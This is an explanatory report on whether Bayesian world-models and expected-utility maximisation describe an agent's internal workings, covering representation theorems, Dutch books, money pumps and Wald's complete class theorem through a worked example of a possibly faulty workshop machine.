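# Are Bayesian world-models and expected-utility maximisation adequate models of what happens inside an agent?

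## The Bayesian account of an agent and three ways to read it

Decision theory, economics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence share a description of an agent that acts under uncertainty, which this report calls the *standard account*. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment research that works on the theory of what agents are, often add that the agent keeps its picture of the world as small as its decisions allow.

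The account specifies which action the agent takes. Whether it also describes the processing that leads a person, an animal or a trained neural network to that action is a separate question. Arguments easily go wrong when one side defends a claim about behaviour while the other attacks a claim about mechanism.

### The parts of the account

Maloney and Zhang's *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (2010) builds the account from three sets and a few functions. A *state*, s, is a fact about the world that matters to the decision and that the agent cannot see directly. An *observation*, o, is the information the agent gets from its senses or instruments. An *action*, a, is one of the options open to the agent.

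The *prior*, P(s), is the probability the agent gives to each state before it takes the observation into account. The *likelihood*, P(o|s), is the probability of getting that observation if the state is s. Bayes' rule turns these into a *posterior*, the probability of each state once the observation is in:

$$P(s\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(o\mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The denominator is the total probability of the observation across all states, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

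*Utility*, u(a,s), is a number for how good it is to have taken action a when the state is s. Only comparisons matter: adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every choice as it was. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of its utilities over the states, each multiplied by the posterior probability of that state. *Argmax* is the rule that selects whichever option scores highest. Put together, the agent's action is

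$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a,s)$$

If the action can change the state, the probabilities must also depend on the action, and the textbook chapter *Simple Decisions* gives the formula in that form.

A *policy* is a function that maps an agent's observations, and any goal it is given, to an action or to probabilities over actions. Maloney and Zhang call it a decision function and remark that this modest function has to model all of perception and cognition. The formalism doesn't specify how the function is computed, so any two mechanisms that turn the same observations into the same actions have the same policy.

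### A machine that may be faulty

A workshop has a machine that is faulty with probability 0.2. A test beeps with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and with probability 0.1 if it is sound. Replacing the machine costs 30. Running it costs 100 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound. The states are "faulty" and "sound", the observations are a beep and silence, and the utilities are the costs with a minus sign.

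The probability that the machine is faulty and the test beeps is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the machine is sound and the test beeps is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of a beep is therefore 0.26, and the posterior probability of a fault after a beep is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. Running the machine then has an expected utility of −69, compared with −30 for replacing it, so the agent replaces it. The probability of silence is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, and the posterior probability of a fault after silence is 0.02/0.74, or 0.027. Running the machine then has an expected utility of −2.7, so the agent runs it.

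The same sums rank whole policies. With two observations and two actions, and leaving out policies that choose at random, there are only four:

| After a beep | After silence | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| replace | run | 9.8 |
| run | run | 20 |
| replace | replace | 30 |
| run | replace | 40.2 |

The Bayesian agent's policy has the lowest average cost. Without the test, the agent would run the machine at an average cost of 20, so the test saves it 10.2.

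Two different controllers could run this machine. One, the calculator, goes through the arithmetic above each time. The other is a two-line table: "beep: replace; silence: run". It could be a microphone wired to a relay. It has no prior, computes no posterior and keeps no record of costs. On this task it always does what the calculator does, so its average cost is also 9.8. Someone who sees only the beeps, silences and actions cannot tell the two apart, however long she watches.

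She also could not infer the calculator's beliefs from its choices. It replaces the machine whenever the posterior probability of a fault exceeds 0.3, where 100 times that probability equals the replacement cost. Any prior between about 0.046 and 0.79 puts the posterior above 0.3 after a beep and below 0.3 after silence. A calculator that assumed at the start that half of all machines are faulty would therefore make the same choices as one that started with the correct proportion.

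### Three readings

On the *behavioural reading*, the agent acts as if the standard account were true of it. The calculator and the table both qualify. Careful statements of the account usually mean only this. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, explains that, given a set of alternatives, one can construct a probability assignment and a utility function such that the agent chooses as an expected-utility maximiser with those probabilities and utilities would. He adds that nobody sensible recommends explicit calculation for every decision. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) extends the "as if" idea to thermostats, arguing that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, whether or not it is one.

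Choices that fit no probabilities and utilities would refute the behavioural reading. Carlsmith's example is someone who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies. No assignment of utilities fits these preferences, because puppies would need both a higher and a lower utility than mud. The reading can also become too easy to satisfy, since even a rock maximises a utility function that rewards sitting still. Carlsmith replies that this objection confuses two questions: whether a system has preferences over some set of alternatives, and whether a given set of preferences fits expected utility. Only the second has a clear mathematical answer, and he leaves the first open. The behavioural reading therefore has content once someone has specified the alternatives and has a reason to attribute preferences among them to the system.

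The *informational reading* holds that the agent's internal state carries the information in a Bayesian posterior, however the agent encodes or produces it. The table meets this condition. The task has only two posteriors to distinguish, and the table's relay is in one position after a beep and another after silence, so anyone who knew the prior and the test's error rates could work out from the relay's position whether the posterior is 0.69 or 0.027. The condition is easy to meet with a single test and harder to meet when long histories of observations lead to many different posteriors. Recovering the posterior from an agent's internal states across many histories, including new ones that weren't used to build the decoder, would support this reading. A pair of histories that call for different posteriors but leave the agent in the same internal state would be evidence against it.

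An agent with that defect may still act perfectly. If the price of a replacement rises to 80, the best policy is always to run the machine, because running it costs 69 on average even after a beep. A controller with no microphone then does as well as any other. This controller satisfies the behavioural reading on this task but fails the informational one, because nothing in it registers whether the test beeped.

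The *algorithmic reading*, the strongest of the three, is that the agent internally computes probabilities and expected utilities, compares the expected utilities and picks the action with the highest. The calculator does this, but the table does not. Some agents fall in between, such as a controller that computes the posterior and checks whether it exceeds 0.3. It computes a probability but no expected utility, because its designer already used the utilities to set the threshold. The account therefore describes how the controller forms beliefs but not how it chooses.

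Direct evidence for the algorithmic reading has to come from the agent's internal workings. An investigator would look for one internal quantity that tracks the probability of a fault and others that track the costs, and would then change them. If the reading is right, raising the internal fault probability from 0.027 to 0.5 while the test is silent should make the agent replace the machine. A complete description of the mechanism that included no such quantities would refute the reading, however good the agent's choices were.

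### How far behaviour can reach inward

Good performance is weak evidence about mechanism. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, call near-ideal performance a necessary but weak criterion and show how a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally. Maloney and Zhang describe two tasks from Janetos and Cole's work on animals. The animals performed almost as well as an optimal algorithm, but a very simple behavioural rule would have done about as well as they did.

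Performance below the best achievable does not refute even the algorithmic reading, because an agent can carry out the Bayesian computation correctly on mistaken priors, likelihoods or gains. Maloney and Zhang call such agents "imperfectly optimal observers". For example, a calculator with the mistaken prior that only 4 per cent of machines are faulty follows the formula exactly. It reaches a posterior of 0.27 after a beep and runs the machine every time, so its average loss is 20, compared with 9.8 for the relay.

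Maloney and Mamassian instead propose a *transfer test*. If an agent stores its prior, likelihoods and utilities separately, it should be able to use one of them in a new task without relearning everything else. In the workshop, we could test this by announcing that a replacement now costs 80. The calculator would stop replacing machines at the next beep, while the table would keep replacing them and pay 22.8 on average when it could pay 20. Maloney and Zhang describe a companion *comparison test*, in which the experimenter estimates the agent's prior from two different tasks and checks whether the estimates agree. They consider a mismatch a serious reason to doubt the whole Bayesian approach, because the approach is so flexible that it can usually fit the data from a single experiment after the fact.

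These tests are much better than counting successes, but they do not settle the matter. A larger table, with one line for every combination of observation and price, would also pass the workshop's transfer test. Each additional situation requires a bigger table, which makes this explanation less plausible but does not rule it out. The tests also show that the behavioural reading always holds relative to a range of situations. For example, the two-line table acts as if it maximised expected utility while the price is 30, but not across both prices.

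### Who uses the account

One use is prediction. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument that artificial general intelligences will behave as if they maximised expected utility. According to this argument, an agent that does otherwise is open to a series of trades that guarantees it a loss, and sophisticated systems are unlikely to be so exploitable. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, makes a related argument that strong optimisation will remove any incoherence obvious enough for humans to foresee. Both arguments use the behavioural reading. The Arbital article concedes that even an advanced agent could not follow probability theory and decision theory exactly, and could at best run an approximation that needs less computation.

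Engineers use the account for design, and here the algorithmic reading can be true because a programmer made it so. *Simple Decisions* includes a program that loops over the available decisions, computes the expected utility of each and keeps the best. Another textbook chapter, *One-Off Decisions*, describes a delivery robot that must choose between a short route with a 0.2 chance of an accident and a long one with a 0.01 chance, and must also decide whether to wear protective pads. Taking the short route with pads has the highest expected utility, 83, compared with 80.6 for the short route without them. But the algorithm in that chapter returns a finished policy, so a designer could run it once on another computer and install only the resulting table in the robot, which would then do none of the Bayesian calculation itself.

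In theoretical work, the account also serves as an ideal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI as a point of contrast. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that assigns probabilities to all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, so no physical system can implement it.

Cognitive scientists use the account to explain people and animals, and here the readings are easiest to confuse. Maloney and Zhang distinguish two uses of the same mathematics. An experimenter can use the ideal observer as a benchmark to measure people against, without claiming that their vision is in any sense Bayesian, or can use the mathematics as a process model of perception. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, cites a recent textbook's strong claim that the human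 mind behaves like a capable data scientist. Levy objects that such models appeal to approximations, so they cannot show that people are rational by Bayesian standards.

In the crudest version of the account, the agent lists every possible world, updates the probability of each and averages utility over the whole list. Some defenders of the account in agent foundations define a Bayesian agent by its behaviour and instead picture its inside as a compact, program-like causal model, which the agent updates locally and consults only for the differences between its options. The objection that no brain could hold the full list does not apply to this view. But the view is still a claim about mechanism, and the behavioural definition does not support it.

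### Why anyone should believe it

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) starts from the point that the formula's place in every textbook is no reason for an artificial intelligence to follow it. The formula's defenders offer two better reasons, coherence and simplicity. The coherence argument is that an agent whose choices fit no probabilities and utilities will sometimes choose options that are worse by its own standards, and that training, evolution or the agent's own reflection will tend to remove such choices. The simplicity argument is that when an agent does well across a wide range of situations, a set of beliefs, a set of goals and an argmax may be the shortest explanation of everything it does. Coherence is a property of choices, so the first argument can establish at most the behavioural reading unless something else connects choices to mechanism. Simplicity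 might provide that connection if the shortest explanation of an agent's behaviour were also the most likely description of its internal mechanism.

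## What representation theorems prove about an agent

The claim that coherent choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities rests on *representation theorems*. According to these theorems, an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks its options as if it were maximising some quantity, usually expected utility. The best-known ones are due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, to Leonard Savage, and to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker.

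### Utilities from choices between lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns *lotteries*, lists of outcomes that each have a known probability. The notation X ≿ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, and it is indifferent when X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

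| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | The comparisons never run in a circle. |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | No lottery is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the matter. |
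| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference alone. |

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can violate this axiom even though it has to do something when it faces two options. For example, someone torn between two job offers may still be torn after one employer adds a small bonus. If she had been indifferent, the bonus would have decided it, so she has a gap in her preferences. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann's description of completeness as "perhaps the most questionable" axiom.

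The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

$$X\succsim Y\iff \sum_x P_X(x)\,u(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x P_Y(x)\,u(x)$$

where P_X(x) is the probability that X gives outcome x.

The proof derives utilities from the agent's indifference between outcomes and gambles. Suppose the owner of the workshop can face no bill, a bill of 30 or a bill of 100. Give no bill a utility of 1 and the bill of 100 a utility of 0. Completeness and continuity guarantee that there is some probability at which she is indifferent between a bill of 30 for sure and a gamble that gives no bill with that probability and a bill of 100 otherwise. If the probability is 0.7, the bill of 30 gets a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces each lottery to an overall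 chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the owner prefers lotteries in which it is higher.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Using 0 and −100 instead gives the bill of 30 a utility of −30, as in the original example. The theorem allows no other freedom, because every utility function that fits the preferences has the form αu + β, with α positive. Ratios between differences in utility therefore stay fixed. On both scales, the drop in utility from no bill to a bill of 30 is three-sevenths of the drop from a bill of 30 to a bill of 100.

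A more cautious owner might accept the gamble only when the chance of no bill reaches 0.9, and the bill of 30 would then have a utility of 0.9. This utility describes how she gambles, which may reflect how much she minds paying, how much she dislikes risk, or a rule of thumb she learned. The theorem does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Probabilities from choices between acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Savage's theorem of 1954 derives them too. An *act*, in his framework, is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and the agent ranks acts without anyone having told it how probable the states are. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function u unique up to the same rescaling as before, such that the agent prefers acts with a higher value of

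$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. That is the formula for finitely many states. Savage's own proof needs infinitely many, though later theorems cover finite cases.

He infers probability from bets. The owner chooses between winning a prize if the machine is faulty and winning the same prize if it is sound. If she prefers to bet on "sound", she considers that state more probable. A wheel with five slots that she considers equally likely can turn this comparison into a number. If she is indifferent between winning the prize on a fault and winning it on slot one, her probability of a fault is 0.2.

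Jeffrey and Bolker drop the separation between acts, states and consequences. Their agent ranks propositions, and "I run the machine" is a proposition like any other. The desirability V of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true:

$$V(A)=\sum_s P(s\mid A)\,V(A\wedge s)$$

Since the probabilities are conditional on A, the formula covers actions that change the state, which Savage's does not, but its uniqueness result is weaker. Suppose rain and dry weather each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities −1 and 1. If dry weather instead has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, and rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −2, the average is still 0, and the agent still ranks dry weather above not knowing and not knowing above rain. More generally, if the average desirability is 0, multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + cV, where V is its desirability, and dividing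 its desirability by the same factor preserves the whole ranking, as long as the factor is positive for every proposition. The probabilities are unique only if desirabilities have no upper and no lower limit, in which case every c except zero makes the factor negative for some proposition.

### Beliefs that no choice reveals

Savage's uniqueness result doesn't let us infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, because it holds only among descriptions in which utility is independent of the state. Before any test, the machine has a 0.2 probability of being faulty and a 0.8 probability of working. Weighting the faulty state four times as heavily gives 0.8 and 0.8, which normalise to 0.5 and 0.5. If we also divide every utility in the faulty state by four, the ranking of acts by expected utility doesn't change, so the same choices fit both sets of probabilities.

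| Description | Option | If faulty | If sound | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault has probability 0.2 | run | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| | replace | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Fault has probability 0.5 | run | −25 | 0 | −12.5 |
| | replace | −7.5 | −30 | −18.75 |

Both scores have shrunk by a factor of 1.6, so running the machine is still better. The score of any act defined on these two states shrinks by the same factor. Elliott describes the general method in the undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. It is to choose any probability function that gives positive probability to each state that had it before, then adjust the utilities to offset the change.

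Observing the owner for longer doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. After a beep, the second description gives a fault probability of 0.9 and scores of −22.5 for running and −9.75 for replacing, so the owner replaces the machine, as she does under the first. After silence, she runs it under both. Changing the price of a replacement doesn't distinguish them either, though it would reveal an owner who had the original costs and a different prior.

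The second row of beliefs could belong to an owner who thinks a fault is as likely as not, but whose insurer refunds three-quarters of any bill if the machine was faulty. If we didn't know about the insurance, we would infer that she gives a fault a probability of 0.2. Savage's bets would mislead us in the same way if a prize were worth only a quarter as much to her when the machine is faulty. She would prefer to bet on "sound", because her preference between bets depends on each state's probability multiplied by what the prize is worth to her in that state.

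Savage excludes these cases by assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. His axioms enforce only part of this assumption. One of them forbids reversing the ranking of consequences between states, as someone does who wants an umbrella when it rains and an ice cream when it is sunny. But an owner whose stakes shrink in one state still ranks the bills in the same order in both. Her preferences satisfy every axiom, so the rest of the assumption is a choice about how to describe her.

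One reply is to describe consequences more fully, for example as "a bill of 30, less the refund". This deals with insurance but works less well when the state changes how much the agent cares about a consequence. Money may mean less to a person who has fallen gravely ill. Suppose we write the illness into the consequence. Savage's framework admits every function from states to consequences, so it then includes an act that makes her "rich and gravely ill" in the state where she is healthy. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems misdescribe agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that people are arguably such agents.

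### Which alternatives are real rivals

The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000 while keeping the utilities fixed. He replaced each probability p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and changed the rule for combining them with utilities. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by the new number, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. In the workshop, a fault gets 2.8 and a sound machine 8.2. Running the machine scores (2.8 × −100) + 100 = −180, and replacing it scores −270. These are nine times the original scores, so the choices are the same, but the new numbers are not probabilities and the rule is not expected utility.

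Zynda concluded that only what all such descriptions share is real. On his view, the owner really does think "sound" more likely than "faulty", but "four times as likely" is an artefact of the scale. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that she thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident than her neighbour. And if the alternatives include state-dependent utilities, the descriptions no longer agree even on which outcome she thinks more likely. The weight of four used in the table above makes a fault as likely as not, and a weight of ten would make it more likely than not.

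Elliott thinks Zynda's example is less threatening than it looks. We can record a length of m metres as m or as 10 to the power m. On the second scale, we have to multiply the lengths of two rods laid end to end instead of adding them, and rewrite the physical laws, but the rods are the same. Zynda's scheme changes the format in the same way. Each new number depends only on the old one, and beliefs and utilities still vary independently.

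The state-dependent scheme fails that test because it can give different probabilities to two events that had the same one, so it describes a different psychology. A scheme with an added attitude to risk may also describe a different psychology. Suppose the owner's degrees of belief are 0.45 for a fault and 0.89 for a sound machine, and she squares them to weight the outcomes. The weights are then about 0.2 and 0.8, and a decision rule that uses them reproduces her choices. The test seems to divide the cases correctly, but the theorems still have a gap, since at least some of the rival schemes describe different states of mind that lead to identical choices.

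### Representing an agent and describing it

Meacham and Weisberg note that representing a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, but he goes on protecting her. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because it derives them only from his preferences.

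Inferring an agent's beliefs from a representation theorem requires an extra premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call *Representation Accuracy*. It says that if an agent's preferences fit a unique probability function and utility function, those functions describe the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unjustified or empty. People often break the theorem's axioms, which is a problem for the premise as an empirical claim about people. For example, many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The premise could instead be a claim about what people's minds would be like if they did obey the axioms, but nobody has examined such people, and there are many ways to obey the axioms.

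The other option is to define "belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem delivers. Then the premise is true by definition, but someone who breaks the axioms has no beliefs or utilities in this sense, and someone who obeys them maximises expected utility automatically, so no one could use the advice to maximise it. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) makes the same complaint about the missing link to belief, and proposes deriving norms for preference from probabilities that are justified by their closeness to the truth.

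Their case against inferring what happens inside an agent from its preferences alone is strong, but the representation may still be accurate for a particular agent. It is accurate for the workshop's calculator, because its programmer put the probabilities there.

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how to interpret degrees of belief and utilities. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real, while economists treat them as summaries of preference. He thinks the philosophers' reading is better for describing agents, but that a theory of how agents *should* choose needs the economists' reading. Dietrich and List (2016) side with the philosophers, arguing that utilities and probabilities are mental states because they play the roles of desire and belief in explanations of what people do.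 In contrast, Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even a theorist who wants explanations in terms of everyday psychology should interpret the preferences in her models as facts about choice.

On the functional view, we can at least test for a belief about faults, because it should carry over to new decisions, as in the transfer test. No representation theorem implies that the owner has such a belief. An economist who only wants to predict her orders for new machines may not need her to have one.

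### Utility over whole histories

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of alternatives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that if utility can attach to complete histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what its policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The agent is then certain to get utility 1, and no other policy can do better. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a version for a single run of behaviour, in which the utility function assigns the history that actually happened a higher value than any other.

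Shah argued against inferring *goal-directed* behaviour from coherence. Goal-directed behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If every behaviour maximises something and some behaviours have no goal, then maximising something does not imply having a goal. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as sound but thinks it leaves out an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, rejects Shah's conclusion.

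The usual reply is to restrict utility to outcomes, such as the bill the owner ends up paying. This gives the theory some content, but does not by itself rule out even the worst policy in the workshop, which is to run the machine after a beep and replace it after silence. That policy is optimal for an owner who enjoys large bills. But suppose the same owner, when offered a direct choice between bills, would rather pay nothing than 30, and 30 than 100. Then no utility function over bills fits all her choices. Given those preferences, running the machine becomes less attractive as a fault becomes more probable, and a beep makes a fault more probable whatever her prior, unless she was already certain. Her choices are evidence against expected utility because the same outcomes appear in more than one of them.

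The restriction needs its own justification, since some agents do care about how things come about. Carlsmith describes someone who pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear and a third to get an apple back. We can make her choices consistent by supposing that she prefers oranges to apples on the first occasion, pears to oranges on the second and apples to pears on the third. Carlsmith tests such suggestions by imagining that the agent is offered the alternatives directly. We could assign a man who twitches at random a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. But if he were given two buttons, he would not reliably press the one that creates a world in which he twitches that way. He would twitch until he hit one of them, so the utility function fits his past behaviour without describing his preferences. We need evidence from outside the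 theorems to say which alternatives an agent has preferences about. One proposal is to look for the simplest division of behaviour into goals and a way of pursuing them.

### From preferences to internal states

The theorems support the behavioural reading for any agent that has preferences over a specified set of alternatives and obeys the axioms. But each theorem applies to one ranking at one time, and none implies the other half of the standard account, that the agent will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something. To derive that, we must also assume that after learning something the agent still chooses according to its earlier ranking of policies. Arguments about exploitation are meant to show why the agent should do this, and why it should obey the axioms at all.

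An agent's behaviour can show what information its internal state carries if, after every history of observations, the agent would take or refuse every possible bet as its posterior recommends. When two histories call for different posteriors, there is some bet that the agent takes after one and refuses after the other. If its response depends only on its internal state and the bet on offer, it can't be in the same state after both histories. Its state therefore distinguishes the posteriors, as the informational reading requires. It doesn't matter whether the prior was 0.2 or 0.5, because anyone who knows the weights that separate the two descriptions can convert one posterior into the other. But the premise that the agent would respond correctly to every possible bet is very demanding. Real agents face a narrow range of bets, and over a narrow range a machine with no sensor for the relevant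 evidence can choose perfectly.

Widening the range of choices that satisfy the axioms would not establish the algorithmic reading, on which the agent calculates expected utilities. A table with an entry for every history and every bet would satisfy all the axioms without computing anything. Elliott, a realist about degrees of belief, also accepts that multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding up the products is only one way an agent's beliefs and desires could produce the preferences that expected utility theory describes.

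## Dutch books, money pumps and dominated choices

Representation theorems describe agents that obey the axioms, but they don't explain why an agent would obey them. The coherence argument is meant to explain this. A strategy is *dominated* when another available strategy is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The argument's premises are that agents whose choices fit no probabilities and utilities are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently capable agents do not pursue them. The conclusion is that sufficiently capable agents choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

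Bales traces the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2007 Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an agent's need to avoid "vulnerabilities", instead of assuming its axioms. Yudkowsky argues that many separate theorems point to the same structure, and that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit that structure must be harming itself by its own standards. Most of the dispute has been about the claim about incoherent agents, which is supposed to be mathematical, rather than the claim about capable agents, which is a forecast.

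### Betting at incoherent prices

Suppose someone has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. She will pay 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1.00 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1.00 if it doesn't. If she buys both from a bookmaker, she pays 1.20 and exactly one ticket wins, so she loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

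The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result. An agent names a price p(E) for each event E and agrees to buy or sell any number of tickets on E at that price. If she buys c_i tickets on event E_i, with negative numbers standing for sales, her net gain is

$$G=\sum_i c_i\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}-p(E_i)\bigr)$$

where the symbol in bold is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With finitely many states, a bookmaker can find trades that make G negative in every state if and only if no probability function yields her prices. It is easy to see why probabilities protect her. If the prices are probabilities, the average of G under those probabilities is zero, and a quantity that averages zero can't be negative everywhere.

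The theorem assumes a single price at which the agent will both buy and sell. A more cautious person might pay up to 0.30 for a ticket on rain but demand at least 0.50 to sell one, and pay up to 0.50 for a ticket on no rain but demand at least 0.70 to sell one. No bookmaker can guarantee her a loss, because all these trades are acceptable to someone who gives rain a probability of 0.4. But they are also acceptable at any other probability from 0.3 to 0.5, so her bets don't determine a single probability.

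De Finetti's theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she wins or loses, and that her price for one ticket doesn't depend on the others she holds. Even then, as with Savage's bets, her prices can be a wrong measure of her beliefs if money is worth more to her in one state than in another.

De Finetti also gave a version of the argument without a bookmaker. A forecaster receives a penalty for each forecast, equal to the square of its distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain receive a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 receive 0.50, so the incoherent forecasts are dominated. This result depends on squaring the distance. If the penalty is the distance itself, 0.6 and 0.6 receive a total of 1.00 whether or not it rains, and no other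 pair of forecasts does better in one case without doing worse in the other.

A related scheme targets agents that don't update by Bayes' rule. In the workshop, the prior probability of a fault is 0.2, the probability of a beep is 0.26 and the posterior probability of a fault after a beep is 0.692. Suppose the owner starts with these probabilities but will raise her credence in a fault only to 0.50 if she hears a beep. Before the test, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 0.692 that pays 1.00 if the machine is faulty, with a refund if the test is silent. He also sells her, for 0.05, a second ticket that pays 0.192 if the test beeps. Both prices are fair given her probabilities before the test. If the test is silent, she gets her refund on the first ticket and loses the 0.05 she paid for the second. If it beeps, she collects 0.192 on the second ticket but loses 0.192 on the first, because she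 sells it back to the bookmaker at her new price of 0.50. She is again down 0.05.

This bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will change her mind. The agent also has to buy the main ticket without considering that she will later sell it at a loss. If she foresees the sale, she can refuse the ticket, so the scheme shows a conflict between her present and future credences but doesn't force her to lose money.

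### Trading in circles

A *money pump* uses a person's preferences to guarantee her a loss, as a Dutch book uses her credences. Suppose someone with vanilla ice cream will pay a cent to swap vanilla for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. After three trades she has vanilla again and has lost three cents.

Looking ahead protects her from this simple pump. If she knows that exactly these three offers are coming, she can see that she would trade chocolate for vanilla at the end. Accepting chocolate would therefore leave her with vanilla, which she likes less than strawberry. So she stops at strawberry, which was worth a cent to her. More elaborate pumps, in which the trader keeps renewing offers that she has refused, work on some people who look ahead.

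In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson collected arguments of this kind for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bales finds that the argument for continuity does not establish a guaranteed loss. Consider someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble on A that carried any risk of C. She will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but she gets something she wants each time she pays, so nobody has money-pumped her. Bales concludes that exploitability alone doesn't support all four axioms.

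### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem about dominated policies that comes much closer to what the coherence argument needs. It derives a prior without assuming one. We can illustrate it with the workshop's four policies by dropping the assumption that a fifth of machines are faulty and listing each policy's average cost in each state.

| After a beep | After silence | Cost if faulty | Cost if sound |
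|---|---|---|---|
| replace | run | 37 | 3 |
| run | run | 100 | 0 |
| replace | replace | 30 | 30 |
| run | replace | 93 | 27 |

Running the machine after a beep and replacing it after silence is dominated, because doing the opposite is cheaper whether or not the machine has a fault, so this policy isn't best under any prior. No policy in the table dominates any of the other three, and each of them is optimal for some prior. Always running the machine is best when the probability of a fault is below about 0.045, always replacing it is best above about 0.79, and replacing it only after a beep is best in between.

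Wald's *complete class theorem* generalises this pattern. Let R(s,δ) be the average loss of policy δ in state s. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose at random between policies, then a policy is undominated if and only if it minimises

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,R(s,\delta)$$

for some prior π that gives every state a positive probability. To see why, plot each policy as a point, with its cost in the faulty state on one axis and its cost in the sound state on the other. Random mixtures of policies fill in a polygon between the points, and the undominated policies lie along its lower-left edge. Through any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio between the probabilities of the two states.

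The theorem also covers learning. After every observation that can occur, a policy that minimises average loss for such a prior chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. An undominated policy therefore responds to evidence as a Bayesian with some prior would. This argument does not require a bookmaker who can predict how the agent will change its mind.

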